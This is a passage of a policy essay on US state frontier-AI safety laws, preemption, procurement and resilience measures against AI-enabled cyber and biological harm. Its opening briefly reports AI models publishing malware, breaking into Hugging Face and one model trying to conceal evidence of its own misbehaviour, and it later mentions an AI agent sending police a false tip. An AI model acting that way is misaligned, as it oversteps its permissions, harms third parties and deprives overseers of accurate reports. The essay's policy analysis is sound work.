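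This list would not have covered most of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026. Claude Mythos 5 published malware that ran on 15 real systems, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but these incidents killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The closest match is probably GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt to conceal evidence of misbehaviour during internal use, but OpenAI could argue that this did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public learned of these events because companies and evaluators chose to disclose them.

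A stranger omission is that these laws don't require a developer to report the theft of a model's parameters until somebody is hurt. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and by then a report is of little use for prevention. Extending the reporting duty to thefts and near misses would make it far more valuable, but would also create more paperwork and some false alarms.

The states' reporting deadlines differ more than their definitions. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. All three require a warning to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mythos 5's package was online for about an hour, so a report filed at either the 15-day or the 72-hour deadline would have come too late to stop it, but a report within three days gives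 other companies a better chance of finding the same malware on their systems.

The public will see little of the reports that states receive. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and officials will publish only anonymised summaries, annually from January 2027 in California and from January 2028 in New York. Because there are so few large developers, officials may struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing which company it involved.

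### Audits and whistleblowers

Illinois is the first state to require someone other than the developer to check compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move beyond laws that rely on documents written by developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no such requirement in California or New York.

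The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the developer's unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to do so on its premises and without making copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses whether the staff responsible for safety have real authority. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

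An audit can reveal that a company skipped safeguard reviews it had promised to carry out before each release, which no test of the finished model would show. But an auditor who checks only whether the company follows its own framework can give it a clean report even if the framework is weak, and the company still chooses and pays the auditor. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have a harder job because they would also judge whether the framework was adequate.

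Employees can reveal what an auditor misses, because they know which documents to ask for. California and Illinois forbid developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or that the company has broken the law. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates and pass reports to directors every quarter, except to any director accused in the report.

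Under California law, an employee who shows that whistleblowing contributed to his dismissal wins unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway. He can also ask a court for a quick order to protect him while the case continues.

However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found an alarming log would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The special protection also does not cover talking to the press. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

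The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that President Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI development. The resignation may not have caused the changes, since several models had also broken into real systems that summer.

### Liability

These duties specify in advance what a company must do. Liability makes the company pay for harm after it occurs, which gives it a reason to guard against harms that neither the legislature nor the testers anticipated. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents. If a developer had ignored a CAISI warning about a flaw, that warning would be important evidence for the victims.

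American negligence law asks, roughly, whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would lower the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. Its expected benefit is:

(0.02 − 0.01) × $5 billion = $50 million

A developer that omitted the safeguard would probably be negligent. But if the developer had only $500 million to lose, the safeguard would cost it $10 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $5 million. Liability therefore works worst for the largest disasters, unless the law also requires insurance or lets regulators act earlier.

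Victims also have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused their loss. This is hard if a criminal used three models and a search engine, and harder if the model was open-weight and somebody had altered it.

The state laws do little to help private citizens sue. New York and Illinois expressly give them no right to sue for violations, and in California only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties. All three states' laws leave existing remedies in place, so an ordinary negligence claim remains possible. New York's act also provides that it does not stop a large developer from arguing that someone else was responsible.

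In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks. A liability law could help victims most by changing who bears the burden of proof. For example, it might presume that a developer was at fault if the developer had skipped a test required by its own published framework. This would make developers' frameworks more useful, but it would also give developers more reason to write vague ones.

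### Harms that national-security tests do not look for

If biased software cost 100,000 people an average of $20,000 each in lost wages, the total would be $2 billion. The state laws on catastrophic risk would still not apply, because the loss would come from many separate decisions and discrimination is not among the types of conduct they list. CAISI's tests would not detect the problem either. Other laws deal with such harms, some much better than others.

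**Discrimination.** Civil-rights laws forbid discrimination in hiring, housing and lending whether a person or a program makes the decision. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has expressly barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring and promotion. Investigators can measure that effect without access to the model. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in employment law, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If software puts forward 60% of the men who apply and 42% of the women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below that threshold. The same model might produce no such gap for another employer, so a single test before release would be weak evidence of whether it will discriminate in use.

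**Fraud.** Deceiving people for money is a crime whatever tools the criminal uses. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would increase the penalties for fraud committed with AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Harsher penalties do little to stop fraudsters in other countries, so banks' checks on payments may protect more people. Britain addresses fraud partly through testing, by UK AISI's criminal misuse team.

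**Privacy.** California's AB 2013 required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026, including whether the data contained personal information. The documentation lets people and regulators ask questions they otherwise would not know to ask, but the law does not give anyone a right to have their data removed from a trained model.

**Harm to children.** A California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, also took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must regularly remind known minors that they are talking to a machine. An injured user can sue. A chatbot could encourage a teenager to harm himself without having any of the abilities that CAISI tests for.

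**Job loss.** Unemployment insurance and the rules on notice of mass layoffs help workers who lose their jobs for any reason, including automation. The June draft would add research on how AI affects employment but no new benefit. Anthropic went further in October 2025, when it published policy ideas for different levels of disruption. They began with grants for training workers. For larger job losses they included aid for displaced workers and taxes on AI computing, and for the most extreme case they included public investment funds that would own stakes in AI companies. Anthropic offered these as options to study, and it is easier for a company to suggest a tax than to support a particular bill. But the ideas do address how AI's profits are distributed, which no safety test can affect.

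**Concentration of power.** Antitrust law can restrain a company that abuses its dominance, but it was not written to keep a government and an industry from growing too close. Lau and colleagues recount that in November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, President Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him, and the board did so. Five Democratic senators said Americans deserved to know why the president had intervened. The main remedy is investigation by Congress, which Democrats will control from January. State laws offer two smaller remedies. New York and Illinois will require a privately held large developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. If the state funds the work, California's SB 53 would also produce a plan for a public computing cluster that people outside the big companies could use.

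### Should the testers' remit be wider?

CAISI is small, and a narrow remit gives it a chance to do its job properly. A cyber test also has a clear result, because the model either reaches the protected data or doesn't. Fair treatment is harder to test, because people disagree about what counts as fair and the answer depends on who uses the model and for what.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even when they only book a flight. He said testers need to check more than whether the agent booked the right flight, because it may have made a huge mistake while doing so. If specialists cannot yet test travel bookings well, making CAISI responsible for every consumer harm might produce many weak tests and fewer good ones.

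Politics is another reason for a narrow remit, as Lutnick's complaint about censorship showed. Officials of either party are more likely to keep funding work on bioweapons than work on what chatbots may say. Courts and consumer agencies also know far more about discrimination and fraud than an institute staffed by security specialists does.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objects that the national-security framing neglects everyday harms and encourages secrecy. He told the Associated Press that decisions of such consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The AP article also describes an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip could have put an innocent person under suspicion, a harm that neither tests for catastrophic abilities nor the three state laws on catastrophic risk address.

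Toh's stronger point is about secrecy, but a wider remit would not make the administration publish its testing framework. UK AISI has a fairly narrow remit and still publishes its findings. His point about neglected harms depends on what else the law does. If civil-rights and consumer agencies are well funded, a specialist tester does not weaken them. The danger is that Congress passes a law about catastrophes that also removes state rules about other harms, and then regards AI as dealt with.

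### Preemption

Republicans have tried several times to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

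President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. New York enacted the RAISE Act anyway. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the administration's approach, and Broadband Breakfast reported in June that the effort had stalled in the courts.

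The Great American AI Act draft proposed a more limited version, which would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their general laws on civil rights, privacy and consumer protection. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Lori Trahan's office listed AB 2013 and part of California's law on watermarking AI content among the rules the bill would block. The office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

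The line between rules on AI development and rules on its use is hard to draw. AB 2013, for example, is a development rule because it governs what developers disclose about training, but it helps people whose writing or personal details ended up in a model. Federal duties to manage catastrophic risk would not replace AB 2013.

### The case for one national rule

A company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, and it cannot easily build separate versions for Illinois and Texas. The strictest large state may therefore set the rule for the whole country, including for voters who had no say in it. States also lack the classified knowledge needed to test well for nuclear or biological dangers. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warns of falling behind China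 because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, also supported the draft.

California and Illinois partly accept this reasoning, since their acts stop cities and counties from writing separate rules for frontier developers. But the patchwork is small so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template. A company that meets a 72-hour deadline also meets a 15-day one. The burden would grow if other states chose different definitions, which is possible now that Democrats have won full control of six more state governments.

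### What happens in between

The stronger objection is that a state law can lose its force on the day the president signs a federal one, while a federal system takes time to build. The Commerce Department would have to write rules, license private verifiers and hire staff to supervise them. If this took 18 months, developers would spend half of a three-year preemption with neither state nor federal supervision of their catastrophic risks. If Congress then let the law expire, the federal system would have operated for only 18 months.

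The delay is plausible because CAISI's leadership, budget and legal status are unsettled. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls state lawmakers a "backstop" while Congress is stalled, and says preventing them from acting would be a "generational mistake". Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, opposes preempting state authority over the development and use of AI.

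Congress could avoid the gap by making preemption conditional. A state's audit requirement might lapse only after federal verifiers had started work, and its incident rules only after a federal office was receiving reports. The state laws already contain a version of this. California and New York may designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to theirs or stricter, and a developer can then comply by following the federal rule. Illinois will accept federal compliance in place of its whole act, but under the engrossed text, only if federal law also requires equivalent independent audits. These clauses spare companies duplicate work without leaving a period in which no rule applies. A supporter of preemption would reply that each state still decides whether the federal rule is good enough, so a company still depends on the decisions of several states.

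Lau and colleagues recount a November Politico report that Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would preempt only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal law. States could then require more than the federal law does. Illinois would probably keep its audits for developers with revenue of, say, $1 billion, because the bill's July text requires licensed verifiers only for much larger companies.

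This version largely resolves the sequencing objection, since a state law would stay in force wherever it was stricter than the federal one. But supporters of a single national rule would lose much of what they wanted. Courts would also have to decide what "less stringent" means for a state law with a faster reporting deadline and a lower fine. They could compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole, and the two methods might give different results.

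### Buying on condition of a test

A government can require tests without a general law if it refuses to buy untested models, as OpenAI suggests for federal agencies. Companies that want the contract accept the terms, and the others can still sell elsewhere. The contract could also specify what access testers get, which version they examine and a retest after major updates, all of which are awkward to write into a statute.

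Purchasing is an especially good way to prevent everyday harms, because the buyer knows how it will use the product. An agency buying software to screen benefit claims could test it on last year's claims, compare the error rates for different groups, and refuse to pay until the gaps were acceptable. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. California requires its technology department to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or propose to buy, which at least shows where such tests are needed.

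Contracts are a limited form of regulation. They do not bind developers that never sell to the government, and an agency that downloads an open-weight model may have no seller to negotiate with. Officials can also change the terms quickly and without a vote, so they could favour a company as easily as protect the public. Federal contracts can also weaken other safeguards. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so an agency that agreed to keep a model's risks confidential might free the developer from part of its duty to disclose them.

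## How can society prepare for harms that testing does not stop?

Tests, state laws and government contracts apply to the companies that build frontier models. They offer little protection against somebody who uses a stolen model, or one from a developer they don't cover. Governments, companies and public services can also make likely targets harder to harm, for example by repairing software, watching for outbreaks and rehearsing recovery. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define resilience as the ability of societal systems to "absorb, adapt to, and recover from shocks and harms".

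### Restricting the first model buys time

The case for resilience starts with the fact that matching the abilities of the best models gets cheaper over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government can supervise a handful of developers at the frontier, but to restrict a fixed level of ability, it would have to supervise more and smaller developers every year, and perhaps eventually private citizens.

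Safeguards on the first model do not stop this spread. Some developers publish models without safeguards, and small teams that have a model's parameters can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Parameters also leak. Meta gave its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, and within about a week someone had posted it online.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at cyber attacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that open-weight models are much cheaper to run.

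The delay varies with the task. UK AISI and CAISI later tested how well Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could exploit flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, so the hardest skills may take longer to spread. Goemans and colleagues describe gains from spending more computing power on each answer, so the delay could also be shorter for attackers who do this.

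Restricting the first model can still be worthwhile because it gives defenders several months to prepare. If they don't use that time, they will face the same danger when it ends.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for anything that reduces the expected harm from an AI ability without changing which abilities exist or who has them. They describe a chain of events. Somebody develops an ability, it spreads, a person uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Tests and safeguards act on development and spread. Adaptation acts later, in three ways:

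- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly to attempt.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to cause the initial harm.
- Remedy limits the damage that follows.

The cyber case below comes from Bernardi and colleagues. They do not discuss a biological attack, so the biological case applies their categories to measures Anthropic proposed in its June 2026 framework.

| | Attack on a power grid | Release of an engineered virus |
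|---|---|---|
| Dangerous use | Terrorists use a model to find a way into the operator's network | A group uses a model to plan how to make the virus |
| Initial harm | Part of the grid goes down | The virus infects its first victims |
| Wider effects | Deaths, economic damage, risk of conflict | An epidemic |
| Avoid | International agreements to prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders | Screening of DNA orders; vetting of people who handle the worst pathogens |
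| Defend | AI tools that find and repair flaws; sharing of warnings | Cleaner indoor air; respirators for essential workers |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; rehearsed restarts; compensation | Early detection; treatments and vaccines |

Several imperfect measures can add up to good protection. If avoidance prevented half of all attempts, defence stopped half of the rest and remedy halved the damage from those that succeeded, the expected harm would fall to:

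0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of its original level

This assumes that the measures fail independently, which is optimistic. An attacker skilled enough to get past a company's defences may also know how to destroy its backups.

Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as a way to think of possible measures and do not claim that any particular one would work. In practice, it can be used to find gaps. For example, a hospital that installs every patch but has never practised working without its computers has a defence against cyberattacks but no remedy if one succeeds.

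They also describe resilience as a society's capacity to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the effect. CAISI and UK AISI contribute mostly to the assessment. In one American example of acting early on a forecast risk, two federal research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in a programme to protect infrastructure before AI models that find software flaws had become widespread.

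### Early access for defenders

If a bank's engineers get a new model a month before everyone else, they can run it against the bank's systems and fix the flaws it finds before attackers get it. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports that some AI companies have delayed the wide release of their most advanced models for this reason. The June order's provision for trusted partners gives the practice official backing, but the government has published no criteria for choosing those partners.

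David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the voluntary framework was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). This limit would spare defenders from rechecking their systems after every minor update. But several small improvements can add up to a large one, and under Sacks's reading defenders would not get early access for any of them.

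Early access helps most with software that an organisation wrote itself. A hospital gets most of its software from suppliers, so it can report a flaw but has to wait for the supplier to fix it. Small organisations may also have nobody who can use the model well. Anthropic therefore wants governments to pay for engineers to work inside water utilities, school districts, regional hospitals and rural electricity cooperatives, and for shared security centres to serve them.

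Each new partner with access to the model also creates another opportunity for someone to steal or misuse it. Anthropic would require partners with risky access to protect the model in proportion to the harm that theft or misuse could cause. A rural utility would struggle to meet a strict standard, so it might benefit more from engineers who bring it the results than from access to the model itself.

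### Repairing software faster

After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker must confirm it and write a patch, and every organisation that runs the software must install it. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) describes problems throughout this process. Some companies repair the wrong flaws first. Many open-source programs depend on volunteers who can't keep up, and it is often hard to tell which products contain a faulty component. Operators of critical infrastructure may not know how a flaw affects them.

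Attackers can use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered software flaw within minutes. The security company Mandiant said in March 2026 that exploits appeared an average of seven days before patches.

Alger (2026), citing Reuters, reported in May that US officials were considering cutting the deadline for fixing critical flaws in government systems from an average of two to three weeks to three days. If a patch came a week after the exploit and an agency took all the time allowed to install it, the agency would be exposed for 10 days instead of 21 to 28. A stricter deadline for agencies can't remove the first seven days, because they depend on when the software's maker releases the patch.

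Some evidence suggests that large, well-funded efforts can repair many flaws. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to the Lightwell project. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026), the project repaired more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java software between June and October. It also adapts repairs to the older versions that customers still run, so customers don't have to choose between security and keeping a service online.

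The figure comes from the companies, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the flaws were or how many customers installed the repairs. The early users named in the article include Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Visa, which already had strong security teams. The British pilot projects that helped find and fix over a thousand potential flaws in government systems are more encouraging for public services, though the number of repairs doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented.

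Some of the most useful repairs don't require AI. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that the security firm Modat and the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre found 8,547 systems at wind farms and solar parks in and around the EU that should not have been reachable from the internet. One was a turbine control page with a stop button that anyone with a browser could use. Taking such a page offline protects the turbine from unskilled human attackers as well as from the newest AI models.

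### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

AI models now find flaws faster than people can sort through the reports. The June order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to manage them, and the White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Department of War. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the Treasury's statements suggest it will focus on banks at first.

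Based on official descriptions, a report should go through the following steps:

1. Participants divide up the scanning, so that two of them don't spend money searching the same code.
2. A company that finds a flaw with AI reports it through VINCE, an existing system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
3. Software removes duplicate reports and checks that the flaw is real.
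4. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent.
5. The software's maker repairs the flaw, and the clearinghouse helps get the patch to the organisations that need it.

Specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive doubted the government would add much at the start of this process. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they wanted. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, thought companies had already become much better at separating real flaws from false reports. But he called the final step, telling people about a flaw and what to do about it, "a really important role for the government". Officials know which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so they can help a volunteer programmer choose which of 50 flaws to repair first.

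The clearinghouse could also create new problems. Moussouris said that the team that handles VINCE reports has too few analysts for a programme of this size, and that without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. A central store of unrepaired flaws is an obvious target for hackers. She advised the government to record a baseline now, because without one nobody will be able to tell whether the clearinghouse helped.

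Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security company Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress gave this job before the administration cut the agency back. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies in this market, and Chainguard runs its own clearinghouse, so they have some interest in keeping the government's role modest. The criticism of the Treasury is harder to dismiss as self-interest. Moussouris pointed out that researchers and software makers have built decades of trust with Carnegie Mellon's team and have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has no such relationships.

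Whether companies take part depends partly on their legal risk. A 2015 law protects companies from antitrust claims and some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. When Gold Eagle launched, Congress had authorised these protections only until 30 September 2026. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, suggested contract terms as a possible substitute if the law lapsed.

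FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, objected before the launch that a purely voluntary regime would put the banking system and national security at risk. His objection applies better to small suppliers than to large banks, which have plenty of reason to volunteer. Small suppliers may see only the burden of taking part, even though many other organisations run their software.

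### What an early warning is worth

UK AISI's estimate gives a rough idea of how long defenders have. Suppose the government gets a new closed model 30 days before its release and immediately finds that the model can exploit flaws in software used by hospitals. If an open-weight model catches up four months after the release, defenders have about five months. If it takes seven months, they have about eight.

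Suppose also that software makers need six weeks after a warning to find and repair the flaws. Hospitals then have to install the patches, which the table assumes takes either three weeks (the upper end of the average timeline that Alger gives for US government systems) or six months. Hospitals may need longer than a government office because they can't easily switch off equipment that patients depend on.

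| What people do with the test result | Time needed | Open-weight model arrives in 21 weeks | Open-weight model arrives in 34 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials warn software makers at once; hospitals install patches in 3 weeks | 9 weeks | 12 weeks to spare | 25 weeks to spare |
| Officials wait 13 weeks to warn them; hospitals take 3 weeks | 22 weeks | 1 week late | 12 weeks to spare |
| Officials warn them at once; hospitals take 26 weeks | 32 weeks | 11 weeks late | 2 weeks to spare |
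| Officials warn nobody | No repair | Unprotected | Unprotected |

The test's warning is equally early and accurate in every case, but its value depends on how quickly officials pass it on and hospitals act on it. Hiring a few more technicians might help a hospital that takes six months to install a patch, while a better test would not.

The example understates the danger in two ways. It assumes that attackers wait for an open-weight model, but some may jailbreak or steal the closed one. It also treats the time before the open-weight model arrives as safe. Once a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and within days they may attack hospitals that haven't installed it. A hospital that takes six months to install the patch is therefore in danger for most of that time, even if it finishes before the open-weight model appears.

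### Biological defences

UK AISI's estimate covers only cyber tasks, and biological defences take longer to build than a software patch. Anthropic says that surveillance systems and stockpiles take years to build and that nobody can create them during a crisis. They therefore have to be in place before testing reveals a danger.

Screening DNA orders is meant to keep attackers from getting the materials they need. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and if it finds a worrying match, it checks who the customer is before filling the order. If screening is voluntary, an attacker needs to find only one supplier that doesn't check. Anthropic would make screening compulsory for DNA companies and for manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA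 in the buyer's own laboratory.

Screening applies when someone tries to obtain the materials, a step that the trial by Hong and colleagues left out. It works the same way whether the customer got a plan from a frontier model, an old open-weight model or a textbook. It would miss a sequence whose danger nobody had recognised, which is presumably why Anthropic wants companies to check for "predicted" hazards as well as known ones.

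Disease surveillance can reduce the number of people who fall ill after a pathogen is released, though it can't prevent the release. An ordinary laboratory test looks for a particular germ, so it can miss one that nobody expected. Pathogen-agnostic surveillance instead reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, such as sewage, and looks for anything unusual or rapidly increasing. If infections doubled every three days, finding an outbreak 12 days earlier would catch it four doublings sooner, when it had infected one-sixteenth as many people.

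Early detection helps little without a way to respond. Anthropic proposes stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers, so that power stations and hospitals can keep running even before anyone has identified the germ. It also wants vaccine factories that can switch quickly to a new target, and more research on antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Respirators seem the safest purchase, because they work against any germ that spreads through the air and people can check in advance that they fit. A broad antiviral could save far more lives, but researchers might fail to develop one.

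### Responding after an attack

Organisations can limit the damage from an attack by rehearsing their recovery and keeping backup equipment. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that cities practise restarting the power grid and that hospitals keep backup power. Anthropic also suggests a reserve of slow-to-manufacture hardware, such as the protective relays that guard a grid's equipment. Without spares, an attacker who destroyed these parts could leave a region without power long after engineers had regained control of the network.

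Investigators also need to work out who was responsible. For biological attacks, Anthropic wants accredited laboratories, reference collections of germs and forensic teams ready to travel. A state that expects to be identified might decide not to attack. Outbreaks are rare, and the people who managed one may have retired before the next. After any major biological incident, the government would therefore have to review what went wrong, report publicly and correct the problems by a legal deadline.

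### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Both companies argue that rules for developers will not be enough. The second part of Anthropic's framework lists many biological and cyber measures, several of which would bind organisations that do not build AI. Besides compulsory DNA screening, Anthropic wants deadlines for infrastructure operators to install patches and a requirement that software suppliers publish when they will stop supporting a product. It also proposes funding for national bodies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of flaws as they do now, each in under seven days.

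The third part of OpenAI's blueprint is a "whole-of-government resilience strategy". It briefly supports AI-based defences against biological and cyber attacks, and says that defensive capabilities should grow faster than offensive ones. It says more about what governments and AI companies should do together, such as sharing information about threats, agreeing on how to measure recursive self-improvement, and preparing plans for containing a model.

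OpenAI also counts stronger export controls on advanced chips as part of its resilience strategy. These controls may slow foreign developers, but they affect who can build capable models, so Bernardi and colleagues would not class them as adaptation. The controls would not help a hospital prepare for an attack by a model that already exists.

Anthropic's version is more useful to an official who wants to know what to buy or require. OpenAI's pays more attention to cooperation between countries and to AI systems that developers can't control. Anthropic concedes that work on resilience to loss of control is less mature, but mentions promising ways to detect and shut down such systems. Neither company estimates what its proposals would cost, though both expect governments to pay for much of the work. Both companies would also benefit from the proposals, since they sell the kind of AI model that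 governments would need for AI-based defence.

### Objections

One worry about resilience is that if the government pays to protect hospitals from models that can hack, a company may feel less pressure to make its model safe. Taxpayers would then bear the cost of a danger that the company profits from. Climate policy has a similar tension between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer world. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

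They present adaptation as a complement to controls on developers, and there are practical reasons to keep both. Controls on frontier developers give defenders the time they need. A government that relaxed them because it had started a repair programme would have less time to finish the repairs. To address the complaint about cost, the government could also charge developers for part of the programme.

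The expense is a more serious problem. Anthropic's list ranges from school ventilation to new electrical equipment, and no government will buy all of it. But many of the measures would also be useful without AI. Better disease surveillance would help with a natural outbreak, and a repaired hospital network is safer from ordinary criminals. Governments could reasonably start with such measures, since they would be worth having even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than feared.

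Society will have to choose measures without much proof of what works. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can lock in ineffective measures and waiting can leave society exposed. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, writes in a foreword to their report that global frameworks for managing AI risk are still immature and have significant gaps in evidence. The evidence for the cyber measures described here is mainly counts of repaired flaws, supplied by the organisations that repaired them. The case for the biological measures rests more on how they are supposed to work than on results.

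Some attacks may happen too fast for society to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues note that speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce British pedestrian deaths, but that society took decades to act on the known harm from smoking. AI models improve within months. Some industrial equipment can't be patched, and a new virus could spread widely before anyone had a vaccine. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that open release makes many standard security measures ineffective, and proposes controlling particular high-risk abilities instead of whole models.

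This objection is right about measures that depend on reacting quickly, but less convincing about others. An operator can disconnect an old control system from the internet even if nobody will ever write a patch for it, and a respirator works on the first day of an outbreak. But if a virus spread easily and killed a large share of those it infected, even good preparation would leave terrible losses, so preventing the most capable models from helping people create one would still matter a great deal.

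### Measuring how ready a country is

A model with the same test scores everywhere could do more harm in some countries than in others. For example, a model that can break into hospital networks is more dangerous in a country where hospitals rarely install security patches. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this difference. One of its four authors works at UK AISI, and the others worked on it from Oxford, GitHub and Microsoft.

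The framework sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy dependence on digital services or poor public health. Coping capacity covers what helps a society respond right after an attack, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and how quickly organisations adopt patches. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, such as training security staff or screening DNA orders. Assessors can use public statistics, questionnaires for officials, expert judgment or a mixture.

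Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They found that the country might benefit from better stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies, screening of purchases relevant to chemical and biological weapons, more preparedness training, and closer adherence to good cybersecurity practice across government. They did not calculate an overall score. They also could not say whether Australia's resilience was adequate, because they had no results for other countries and no agreed standard of readiness. They drew useful detail on biological risks from a global index of health security but found no comparable index for cyber risks.

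An overall score might not have helped much. To calculate one, somebody has to decide how many respirators make up for a slow patching system, and that cannot be determined from the data. Each assessment also describes a single moment, and much of the available information was out of date. Gandhi and colleagues recommend treating the results as a preliminary input to planning.

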